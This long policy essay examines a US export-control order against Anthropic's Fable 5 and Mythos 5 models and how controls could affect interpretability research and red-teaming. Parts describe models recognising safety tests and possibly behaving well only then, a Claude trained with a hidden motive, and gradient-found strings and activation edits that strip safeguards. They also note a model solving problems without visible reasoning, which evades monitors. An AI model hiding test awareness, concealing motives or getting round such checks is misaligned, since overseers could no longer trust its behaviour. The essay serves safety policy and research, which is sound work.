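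Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. By the evening of Sunday 14 June it had more than 40 signatures, including those of executives and researchers at Adobe, Zoom, Sophos and Nvidia, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*. Within days it had nearly 150. The signatories wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" and that competing models could do what had alarmed the White House. The signatures show that the worry was widespread in the profession, but they are weak evidence about the Amazon report because, as Moussouris acknowledged, her colleagues had not read it.

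The letter's two main arguments are also in tension. If other models could do the same work, the order kept little from attackers, but defenders could switch to those models too. The signatories could reply that Fable 5 was better at other defensive tasks, even if it was no better at this one.

### What defenders lost

Fable 5's users had no access to it from the night of 12 June until 1 July. Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5, and until the end of June only those on Lutnick's list could get it back. Britain's AI Security Institute lost both models while it was evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

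The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers also lost tools they had built into their work. But Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few of them can have depended on it heavily. The British government asked for an exemption, and a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one.

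Defenders kept some powerful tools. Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models, so Glasswing members apparently kept Mythos Preview. Stamos told Axios that only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn a proof of concept into a fully automated attack. The best-equipped defenders were therefore roughly back where they had been before 9 June. Everyone else could still use Anthropic's Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model.

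The harm to security is mostly a prediction. AI Village, a group that has run public AI red-teaming events at the DEF CON hacking conference, helped draft the open letter. Its *On Fable and Export Controls* argued that attackers are exploiting newly reported flaws faster and faster, and that independent and open-source developers, many of them not American, rely on AI coding agents to keep up. Stamos feared a precedent that "American models can't do defensive security research". Both arguments are plausible, but neither AI Village nor Moussouris named a flaw that went unfixed because of the shutdown. The damage may well have been small, since the shutdown lasted less than three weeks and other good models were available.

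The change to Fable 5's safeguards may have hurt defenders more. To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. When it blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic admits that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objected that routine coding and debugging is the daily work of defence, and that most organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos. Anthropic gave no figure for the extra false alarms, so it is hard to say how much work they disrupt, but the effect did not end when Lutnick lifted the controls.

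### Is using a model over the internet an export?

As applied to ordinary users, the order depended on a new legal claim that answering a foreigner's question exports the model. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had not previously treated a model itself as the controlled item. The unenforced 2025 entry, ECCN 4E091, covered only weights, not hosted access.

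To count as "technology", the two models must be needed to develop, produce or use some item, and Lutnick did not name one. Even if a model is technology, the licence requirement applies only when the company exports or "releases" it. A user of Fable 5 sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or source code.

In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that using software on someone else's server is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies have widely relied on those opinions, which were still on the bureau's website after the June order. The bureau's 2022 guidance on penetration testing took the same approach. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. The House would have had little reason to pass it if BIS already had that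 power.

The government's best reply is probably that foreign companies could copy much of a model's ability through distillation, without ever holding its weights. Distillation means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, responds by comparing this to compiled programs, which the deemed-export rule leaves out even though an engineer can sometimes work out the source code from them. The comparison is good but not exact, since someone distilling a model can get most of the benefit without reconstructing its inner workings.

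The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have invoked the exclusion for published software. That seems doubtful for a model whose weights nobody outside the company could download.

Rozenshtein considered two narrower readings of the order. A control on the weights would fit the law best, but the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so it would reach only the company's foreign staff. A control on dangerous answers might also work, because instructions for building an attack tool could themselves be controlled technology. That would justify blocking certain answers to foreigners, but it would justify cutting off all foreign access only if Anthropic's safeguards could not be trusted to stop those answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

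Lutnick also required a licence for the whole world, although he relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepted that the risk from foreign military intelligence had "a factual basis in public record" but found no precedent for such a broad requirement on those grounds. Lutnick's other legal ground was a statute on emerging technologies. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked him whether he had followed the statute's procedures for public notice and consultation between departments.

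A court might have settled some of this. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, and it called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

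Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the judge little to decide, and no ruling is publicly known. The encryption cases had ended similarly.

### A letter compared with a rule

BIS published its 2015 proposal on intrusion software, so critics such as Sergey Bratus could dispute it phrase by phrase. The public could read the June letter only after Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Even then, other developers could not tell what would bring them under a similar order, because the letter set no standard for how serious a bypass had to be. Anthropic has since proposed a system for scoring bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. One criterion is how much a bypass adds to what people can already do with existing tools. If Anthropic's tests are right, the method in the Amazon report would score low on that criterion.

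As far as the public record shows, the Commerce Department consulted no one outside in advance. Kessler said that the letter had no interagency review and did not need one. In 2015, objections reached BIS before its proposal could do any harm. Security experts made similar objections in June 2026, but the models were already off by then. Waiting 60 days for public comments would have made no sense if attackers could really have used Fable 5 in the meantime. But that risk is a weaker reason for not asking other departments, which could probably have replied within a day or two.

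The original order had no exemption for defensive work, safety testing or close allies. A later exemption covered a list of named institutions rather than kinds of work. A volunteer in Germany who maintains open-source software could rely on the 2017 Wassenaar exclusions, but had no obvious way to get onto Lutnick's list.

Lutnick withdrew the letter after 18 days, whereas the Wassenaar members took four years to exclude vulnerability disclosure, and Bernstein waited almost five years from his lawsuit to the encryption rule of 2000. Withdrawing a letter to one company requires no international agreement or formal rulemaking. This letter also affected a very large company with many customers, so there was strong pressure to settle. A small developer might have waited longer. Because Lutnick withdrew the control instead of narrowing it, defenders gained no written protection against future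 controls.

### The unpublished framework

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed a gentler executive order. It set out a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The order stated that it did not authorise any mandatory licensing of new models. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a permit system without a statute.

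The restriction on Anthropic made the framework look less voluntary. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's process.

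The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, calls the result a licensing system in all but name. Kessler's remark gives that view some support. The text was still secret by 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists basic points that outsiders could not determine, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

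### Testers outside the United States

Britain's AI Security Institute has a large stake in whether developers may share models with foreign governments. In April it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. The institute also helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June release.

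Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The Financial Times found that the company had declined to give it to the UK institute for testing before release, although similar American organisations had received it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 that month after months of talks, but it did not have Mythos 5.1 either.

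The June order cannot be the direct cause, because Lutnick had lifted it two months earlier. Anthropic may have been following its commitments to the US government or the secret framework, or it may have had its own reasons. The framework probably did not forbid all such sharing, since the British institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

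## How could controls on weights and tools affect interpretability research?

Interpretability researchers usually need more than a model's text answers. How much a control would hurt them depends on what kind of access their research question requires.

### What each level of access can answer

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument for deeper access. An auditor with black-box access can only query a model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access adds everything else, including the weights and the ability to train the model further. At the time, outside audits of the leading closed models had relied mainly on black-box access, as far as the public knew.

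An auditor needs only text outputs to find out whether a model will explain how to build a weapon when asked. The developer's documents can't settle that, because they only describe the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit and notes that it carries fewer risks than deeper access. But an auditor can try only a tiny share of possible requests, so finding no failures is weak evidence that there are none.

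Activations are the lists of numbers that a model computes while it processes text. Researchers need them to find out whether a model has recognised a safety test without saying so. A model that recognises tests might behave well only during them. Asking the model is unreliable. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) explains that the question itself suggests a test is under way, and that models do not always explain their own behaviour accurately.

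Anthropic read the activations instead. One test checked whether Claude would do something destructive while coding, such as deleting important files. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the activations showed signs that Claude recognized the test 16 percent of the time, though Claude never mentioned it. The figure was 26 percent on a popular coding benchmark and under 1 percent in real conversations. Nobody can check these percentages directly, but a working tool should show a gap like this between tests and ordinary use.

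A gradient shows how much a result would change if each number in a calculation changed slightly. Researchers use gradients to search for inputs that make a model fail, including strings of characters that look like nonsense. Without gradients, nonsense strings that defeat a model's safeguards are very hard to find, because no person would think of typing them. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, began as gradient searches on an open model. Researchers can therefore sometimes manage without the target model's gradients, but only if they have another model's.

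Researchers need the right to modify a model to find out whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it. They have to train the model a little further and see whether the ability comes back. They can also alter the model's activations while it runs to learn whether an internal pattern causes a behaviour or just accompanies it.

In the comparison by Casper and colleagues, copying the model is the only task that strictly requires holding the full weights. An auditor could do everything else through a flexible enough interface on the developer's servers, which they call "de facto white-box" access. But the auditor has to trust the developer to run the right model and keep it available. An outsider who wants to recheck a finding after the developer has retired the model needs a copy of the weights.

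### What outside evaluators get

Developers still give outsiders much less than this. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators often get only black-box access and days rather than weeks to work. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had Claude Sonnet 4.5 for about a week. The code also calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, with white-box access for models far more capable than earlier ones. The US government's testers at CAISI also lack the time and access for rigorous tests, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*.

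A newer arrangement puts evaluators inside the company. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a pilot in which four outside groups, including the interpretability company Goodfire, would work in a secure on-site environment (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). One group, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months. OpenAI's chief executive had promised "employee level" access, but NPR reported that the pilot was much more restrictive (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In December Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

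Developers' reluctance to share the weights of closed models is currently a bigger obstacle than export law. A control on weights would matter most when a developer was willing to share them with a foreign researcher.

Interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's servers could still raise that problem. The weights never cross a border, but Charnock and colleagues warn that activations and gradients can help someone reverse-engineer parts of a model, possibly even its weights. An export lawyer would therefore have to ask whether recorded activations and gradients count as controlled technology.

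Restricting how fast data can leave a model could slow interpretability research. The 2025 rule on weights called for special care with interfaces faster than about 63 kilobytes a second for a one-terabyte model. In Llama 3.3 70B, a mid-sized open model, the activations at one layer for one token (a word or piece of a word) are 8,192 numbers, which take up about 16 kilobytes. If a closed one-terabyte model's activations were no larger, a researcher could record about four such sets a second without exceeding that speed. At that rate, recording 80 layers for a passage of 1,000 tokens would take almost six hours.

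### Research that needed open weights

Researchers can study an open model without asking its developer, and several recent projects show how much interpretability depends on this.

One began inside a company, Anthropic, which introduced natural language autoencoders in May 2026. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the method turns activations into readable sentences using two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy writes a short description of an activation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, which pushes the first copy to put useful information into its description. The pairs scored 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing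 the average activation and 1 is perfect.

Anthropic then tested the method on a version of Claude it had trained to have a hidden motive. An AI auditor using the descriptions found the motive 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent for auditors using other tools. Both rates are low, and Anthropic warns that the descriptions sometimes contain invented details. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment because they don't have Claude's weights. But Anthropic published its training code and finished readers for several open models. According to a comment on a forum post by instagraham, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, these were Qwen 2.5, two sizes of Gemma 3, and Llama 3.3.

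Others have since tested and extended the method. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) fine-tuned four base models to hint at a secret word without ever saying it, using "moon", "ship" and "snow" in turn to make twelve test models. It then applied readers trained on the original models to the fine-tuned ones, without retraining the readers. The readers' descriptions named the secret word at 14 to 27 percent of positions in the text.

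This experiment required both modifying the models and reading their activations, which ordinary hosted access does not allow. The result is promising for auditors, who will often receive a fine-tuned copy and lack the resources to train a new reader for each one. However, a reader might infer the word from hints in the text without detecting anything the model was concealing.

In Goodfire's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata revisits InceptionV1, an early image model whose last layer had convinced many researchers that neurons (the network's individual computing units) were too tangled to understand. Almost none of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. In a version with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent were. This comparison required changing the network's design and examining its neurons one by one. Cammarata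 calls the wider claim, that networks are already understandable, a working hypothesis.

Much of this work is international. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which builds on Anthropic's method, had support from a Danish foundation and a Danish ministry. Because Anthropic published its code and readers, researchers in Denmark could use them without anyone applying for an American licence.

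### Do the findings carry over to stronger models?

A control on closed weights would hinder researchers little if everything they learned from open models also applied to the best closed ones. The evidence that it does is mixed, and methods seem to transfer better than particular findings.

Training made Anthropic's readers more informative on three Claude models of very different ability. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that Opus 4.6 chose a rhyme before writing the line that led up to it, as earlier research had found in Claude Haiku 3.5, a small and much weaker model. Cammarata reports that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. But the Claude results come from one company's models, and none of this proves that a discovery on a small open model will hold for a different developer's best system.

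A trained reader is much less portable than the method that produced it, because each reader learns to interpret the activations of a single model. The secret-word experiment shows that a reader can still work after its model is lightly fine-tuned, but a new model generally needs a new reader, and training one requires access to that model.

The biggest gap is in studying behaviour that appears only in the strongest models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Safety teams that rely on reading that reasoning may therefore miss more. Researchers who want to study this ability can't use a weaker model that lacks it.

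Open models may acquire such abilities later. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). If other abilities follow a similar pattern, independent researchers could study them after months rather than years. That delay still hurts safety work, because the closed model is already in use. Many researchers also can't afford the hardware to run the largest open models, and the models for which Anthropic released readers are far smaller.

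### How a rule could catch a tool without naming it

Control lists often cover things connected with an item, as the 2013 entries on intrusion software did. A future rule on model weights could similarly cover software "specially designed" to develop or use the listed weights, and the know-how to do so.

The main risk for interpretability would come from the term "development", which the American regulations define as all stages before serial production, including design research and the testing of prototypes. Anthropic used its activation readers to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, which could well count as testing a prototype. The term "use" is a smaller risk because it applies only to technology that covers all six listed activities, from operation to refurbishing, and few interpretability methods cover overhaul, which is one of the six.

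Suppose a government adopted such a rule for the weights of advanced closed models. It would affect different tools very differently.

A library for reading activations records the internal numbers a model produces as it runs. If the code is public, the exclusion for published software should protect it. A private version that works on any model would also be hard to describe as specially designed for the controlled ones. The controls are more likely to apply if a company adapts the library to one closed model and sends that version to a foreign auditor.

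A feature dictionary breaks a model's activations down into recognisable concepts. Anthropic trained one on Mythos Preview, a closed model, and *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that work, lists features such as "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". The dictionary does not contain the model and cannot answer questions by itself. The 2025 entry for weights probably would not have covered it, since training a dictionary should take far less computation than the entry's threshold. A rule on technology for "development" might cover it, because knowing where a concept sits inside a model could help someone change the model. But the recipient would also need the model's weights or activations to make much use of the dictionary.

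A natural language autoencoder for the same model would be in a much worse legal position. Both halves start as copies of the model under study, and the half that writes the descriptions keeps the whole architecture, so sending it abroad would mean sending a modified copy of the closed model. The 2025 entry would probably have required a licence for that export if the closed model's training had crossed the threshold.

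Another kind of reader, the activation oracle, could avoid this. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes it as a "low-rank fine-tune", so its developer can store the changes as a small separate file. A foreign auditor could receive only that file and run it on the developer's servers. Two tools with almost the same purpose could therefore need different permissions because of how their makers built them.

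Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rhyme Claude was planning by replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description of an activation and feeding the difference back into the model. This worked about half the time. They published the method, so it would fall outside the rules. But an unpublished method for changing a controlled model is the clearest case of technology for "development", and researchers might need a licence to discuss one privately with a foreign colleague.

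### Can editing tools remove safeguards?

Methods for editing models can be misused. Someone who can find and change the part of a model's activity that leads it to refuse dangerous requests may be able to stop it refusing. The same instructions might help a developer repair a model or help an abuser make it more dangerous.

But controlling the tools would probably prevent little of this misuse. An abuser needs to modify the model, and anyone who has its weights can already remove safeguards without interpretability research. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which further training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely removed a model's safeguards. For a closed model, protecting the weights from theft prevents much more misuse than restricting the export of interpretability papers.

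The case for a control would be stronger if developers learned to make safeguards that survived ordinary retraining and someone then found an editing method that defeated them. Even then, the developers would need to know the method to fix the weakness, just as the German company needs the exploit from the researcher in Ohio.

### Has any government proposed this?

No government appears to have publicly proposed controlling interpretability tools. *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing ICs* (2025), from the law firm Thompson Hine, describes two main categories in the January 2025 rule, advanced chips and model weights. BIS deleted the entry for weights in November 2026, so a control on related tools would no longer have a listed model to attach to. Officials could still restrict a particular tool or recipient through a private letter, as they did with Anthropic's models, so the lack of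 a public proposal is only partly reassuring.

Losing access to open models is a more immediate risk. In July 2026 some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, according to *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei opposed such bans and wrote that open models without dangerous capabilities are valuable to researchers. The US government decided against a ban, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

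Such a ban could have done more damage to interpretability than the 2025 rule, which exempted published weights. Hedlin notes that most of the capable open models are Chinese. A company like Goodfire would have lost access to the strongest models it could study without another developer's permission. University researchers might have kept their access if the ban covered only companies, but many of these researchers work with companies or rent computers from them.

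## How could controls on red-teaming methods affect safety testing?

Interpretability researchers usually need a model's weights, but red teamers can do much of their work through the chat window any customer uses. They mainly need permission to send requests that look like misuse, and freedom to tell others which ones worked. Company rules and criminal law already limit both, and an export control on red-teaming methods would add another restriction.

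### Four activities a rule could restrict

A graduate student might discover that a company's chatbot gives dangerous advice when she words her request a certain way. A rule on red-teaming methods could restrict running such tests, keeping the prompts and tools, reporting the flaw to the company, or publishing the method.

Running the test does little harm by itself. If the student keeps the chatbot's answer to herself, nobody else learns anything dangerous. Without tests like hers, the company may learn of the weakness only after someone has exploited it. But a person who really wants the advice can send the same prompt and claim to be a tester.

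If a red-teamer saves her prompts and the software that sends them, she can check whether the next version of a chatbot has the same weakness. Other researchers need the same prompts to compare models fairly. But anyone who stole the collection would have prompts and software ready for misuse. It is also hard to predict how export law would treat the collection. Automated testing software might resemble the commercial penetration-testing tools that Wassenaar members still control. Regulators might or might not treat the prompts, which are ordinary text, as controlled technology.

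Telling the company is the safest way to share the finding, because the company already controls the model and is best placed to fix it, though the details could leak on the way. A future rule could copy the Wassenaar exclusion for vulnerability disclosure, but that would help the student only if a chatbot's bad answer counts as a vulnerability, and many companies say it does not.

Publication reaches other companies with the same weakness, researchers who could build a defence, and people who want the dangerous advice, all at the same time. Because American export rules do not cover published material, a control based on them could miss publication, the riskiest of the four activities.

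### Terms of service and suspended accounts

The student's most immediate problem is probably the contract she accepted when she opened her account. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that most leading AI companies' terms prohibited tests such as bypassing a model's safeguards. To the researchers' knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research.

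The proposal omits most details of its cases to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders cannot check them. It does describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the proposal, who had reported a "visual plagiarism problem" in Midjourney's image generator. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or refund, at a cost of hundreds of dollars.

Longpre and colleagues also drew on informal conversations with other testers. Some researchers chose tamer subjects to avoid trouble, or shared sensitive results only with close contacts. The sample was small and the authors had a stake in the outcome, but they point out that it also left out anyone the risk had deterred from testing at all. They found that much of the research used Meta's Llama models, because testers who download the weights have no account to lose. Open weights therefore help red teamers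 as well as interpretability researchers.

A company could also sue. In the United States, it might do so under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which covers unauthorised access to computers, or Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which covers breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works. Most of the legal threats that Longpre and colleagues cite come from conventional security research. Their nearest example in AI comes from the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which OpenAI argued that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

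The 2024 paper "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposed that companies make two voluntary promises. Under a "legal safe harbor", a company would not sue people who test its released models in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. The company would not be the sole judge of good faith, whereas Meta and Anthropic then were under their own policies. Under a "technical safe harbor", the company would not suspend those testers' accounts. To carry this out, it could let universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers, or give suspended researchers a clear way to appeal.

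These promises would bind only the company that made them, so they could not protect a tester from prosecution. Longpre and colleagues wanted governments to address that risk separately. After seeing an early draft of their paper, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though they still found its scope ambiguous.

Longpre and colleagues argue that safe harbours would not help abusers, because anyone claiming protection would have to justify their conduct afterwards. This is convincing for the promise not to sue, but less so for the promise not to suspend accounts. Suspension stops misuse immediately, and a company that had to investigate first would sometimes let a real abuser keep access in the meantime.

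### Which flaws companies want to hear about

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 companies that sell AI products handle reports of flaws. They found that 36 percent had no public channel for such reports. Among large model developers, the figure was only 8 percent, so the student in Boston would probably have somewhere to report a flaw.

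The company might still reject her report. Only 48 of the 264 companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Every policy that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports about it, but only three of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its own rules, accepted reports about that. Google explained in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing it completely might not be feasible. Other companies said that such behaviour was expected, or that they could not reproduce it reliably.

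Companies may still want to know about flaws they don't reward. Google has a separate programme for reports of abuse, and some other companies informally accept AI reports without paying for them. But the exclusions leave testers unsure of their position. Two-thirds of the policies that mention AI contain some kind of legal safe harbour, compared with 18 percent of the others. Longpre and colleagues had found a year earlier that such promises mostly covered traditional security problems, like breaking into someone else's account. A researcher could therefore read one of these promises without knowing whether it covered a jailbreak.

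Some companies have also written export restrictions into their bug bounty rules. Piao and colleagues report that 38 percent of the policies that mention AI restrict who may take part, compared with 28 percent of those that don't. These restrictions often exclude people who are from certain countries or subject to export controls. The figures combine several kinds of restriction, so they don't measure how many researchers are excluded because of export rules. But a company can exclude researchers over export concerns before any government controls red-teaming methods.

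### The copyright exemption that testers did not get

Section 1201 of the DMCA lets the government grant temporary exemptions every three years, and security researchers already have one. Jonathan Weiss asked for another that would let people bypass controls on generative AI models to study bias and share their methods, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Supporters, including the bug bounty company HackerOne and a group of academics, wanted the exemption to cover other harmful outputs too.

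The proposed exemption had support in government. The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote to stress the value of such research. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, supported one for AI, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. Opponents from the software and entertainment industries called the proposal far too broad. One group feared it would cover Blu-ray players with AI features.

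Shira Perlmutter, then head of the U.S. Copyright Office, recommended refusing the proposed copyright exemption for this research, and the final rule in October 2024 refused it. According to the Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), she accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. But she found that companies' control of their own services was holding researchers back, and an exemption from copyright law could not make a company reopen a suspended account.

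Perlmutter also doubted that the research violated Section 1201. Supporters had pointed to account requirements, request limits, and filters that block harmful answers. On the evidence she had, bypassing these did not appear to count as circumventing an access control on a copyrighted work. It was also unclear whether someone using a hosted chatbot ever gains access to the underlying model.

The decision gave testers no new protection. Its reasoning is still mildly reassuring for the student in Boston, because the office that advises on Section 1201 thought the section probably did not apply to work like hers. But a judge could disagree, and Perlmutter had little evidence on several of the technical points. She suggested that Congress might want to act, and invited researchers to apply again in the next three-year review if they could show that Section 1201 was the obstacle.

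### The Justice Department's promise not to prosecute

The U.S. Department of Justice had addressed part of the problem two years earlier, in May 2022, when it announced that federal prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* requires that researchers access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, and that they try to avoid harming anyone. They must also use what they learn mainly to make that kind of product or its users safer. Someone who finds a flaw and then demands money from the product's owner does not qualify.

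A prosecutor must consult the computer crime section before bringing any CFAA charge. If the section advises against the charge, the prosecutor must inform the Deputy Attorney General, the department's second-ranking official, and sometimes get their approval.

It is unclear whether the student qualifies as a security researcher. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice has arguably failed at safety without a security breach, and the model may be working exactly as its makers built it. Another part of the policy probably helps her more, because it applies no matter what kind of flaw she was looking for. Under that part, breaking a restriction in a website's terms of service is not enough by itself to justify federal charges.

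The policy does not protect the student from the AI company. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes that the policy does not affect civil lawsuits under the same Act. A company that wanted to stop a test could still sue her or, much more cheaply, close her account. The policy also binds only federal prosecutors, and the department could change it without asking Congress.

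### Britain's defence for authorised testers

Some tests can produce material that is illegal to make or possess. A developer that tests whether its image generator can create sexual images of children may create one in the process. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025), British testers risked committing an offence even if they produced such an image by accident. The foundation, a charity that works to remove these images from the internet, received 426 reports of AI-generated abuse material in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 in the same period of 2024.

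The government decided to create a legal defence. Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies* that developers could not otherwise tell when their safeguards had failed. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* now lets the Secretary of State make regulations that protect authorised testers from prosecution for listed offences involving abuse images, extreme pornography, and intimate images made or shared without consent. The list also includes possession of written guidance on abusing children, so tests of text models could qualify.

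Only people the Secretary of State has authorised can use the defence. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as candidates. Ministers may attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend or withdraw it, and charge fees to cover their costs. The regulations can also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine.

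The power came into force on 29 June 2026, but it protects nobody until ministers make the regulations and authorise someone. They do not seem to have made any regulations yet. Section 111 also does not require developers to test anything. Some campaigners thought the government should go further, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*.

Britain's statutory defence is harder to change than the American policy, which the next Attorney General could rewrite, but it covers far fewer people. An independent British researcher without authorisation would still risk prosecution, and an authorised charity could presumably still lose its account if the model's developer objected to the test. Requiring authorisation makes sense for this material, because a defence open to anyone who claimed to be a researcher would give offenders an easy excuse.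 That reasoning is much weaker for tests of whether a chatbot is biased or can be talked into insulting someone, because the output is usually legal.

### When the model refuses to help

Defenders can also run into a model's own safeguards, such as the classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 after the June 2026 shutdown. Even a classifier that catches almost all misuse can be a heavy burden on defenders, because misuse is probably rare compared with ordinary work. If 100 of 100,000 coding requests were malicious, a classifier that caught 99 percent of those but wrongly blocked 1 percent of the rest would stop 99 malicious requests and 999 harmless ones. About ten of every eleven blocked requests would be harmless. To judge the burden on defenders, outsiders would need to know how often a classifier wrongly blocks security work in particular, and how often the user could get the same help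 from another model.

Companies can reduce this burden by giving trusted defenders a less restricted version of a model, as Anthropic does with Mythos for members of Project Glasswing. This keeps a dangerous ability from the public while still letting some defenders use it. But vetting favours organisations that are easy to check. A bank can prove its identity and explain why it needs the model, but a volunteer who maintains open-source software may have little evidence to offer beyond the software itself.

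Earlier programmes for researchers had similar problems. Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression among testers that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get in. Applicants without connections sometimes heard nothing, perhaps because companies had too few people reading applications. Piao and colleagues counted ten companies whose bug bounty programmes were open only to invited researchers and did not publish what they covered.

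Testing may also be less independent when a company chooses its own testers, because it can avoid those likely to embarrass it. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting universities or nonprofits vouch for people, which would weaken the company's control and might let students take part. It would still leave out the many self-taught security researchers who belong to no institution.

Judging testers by their conduct would let more people take part than choosing them in advance, but it works only if any damage they do is small enough to deal with afterwards. A company can reasonably let almost anyone probe a chatbot for bias, but it has good reason to check people first if a successful test could give them a working cyberweapon.

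### Should researchers publish the method?

The argument for withholding a red-teaming method is that copying it takes much less skill than finding it. An expert may need weeks to find a reliable way around a model's safeguards, but once the prompt is published, a reader can paste it in seconds.

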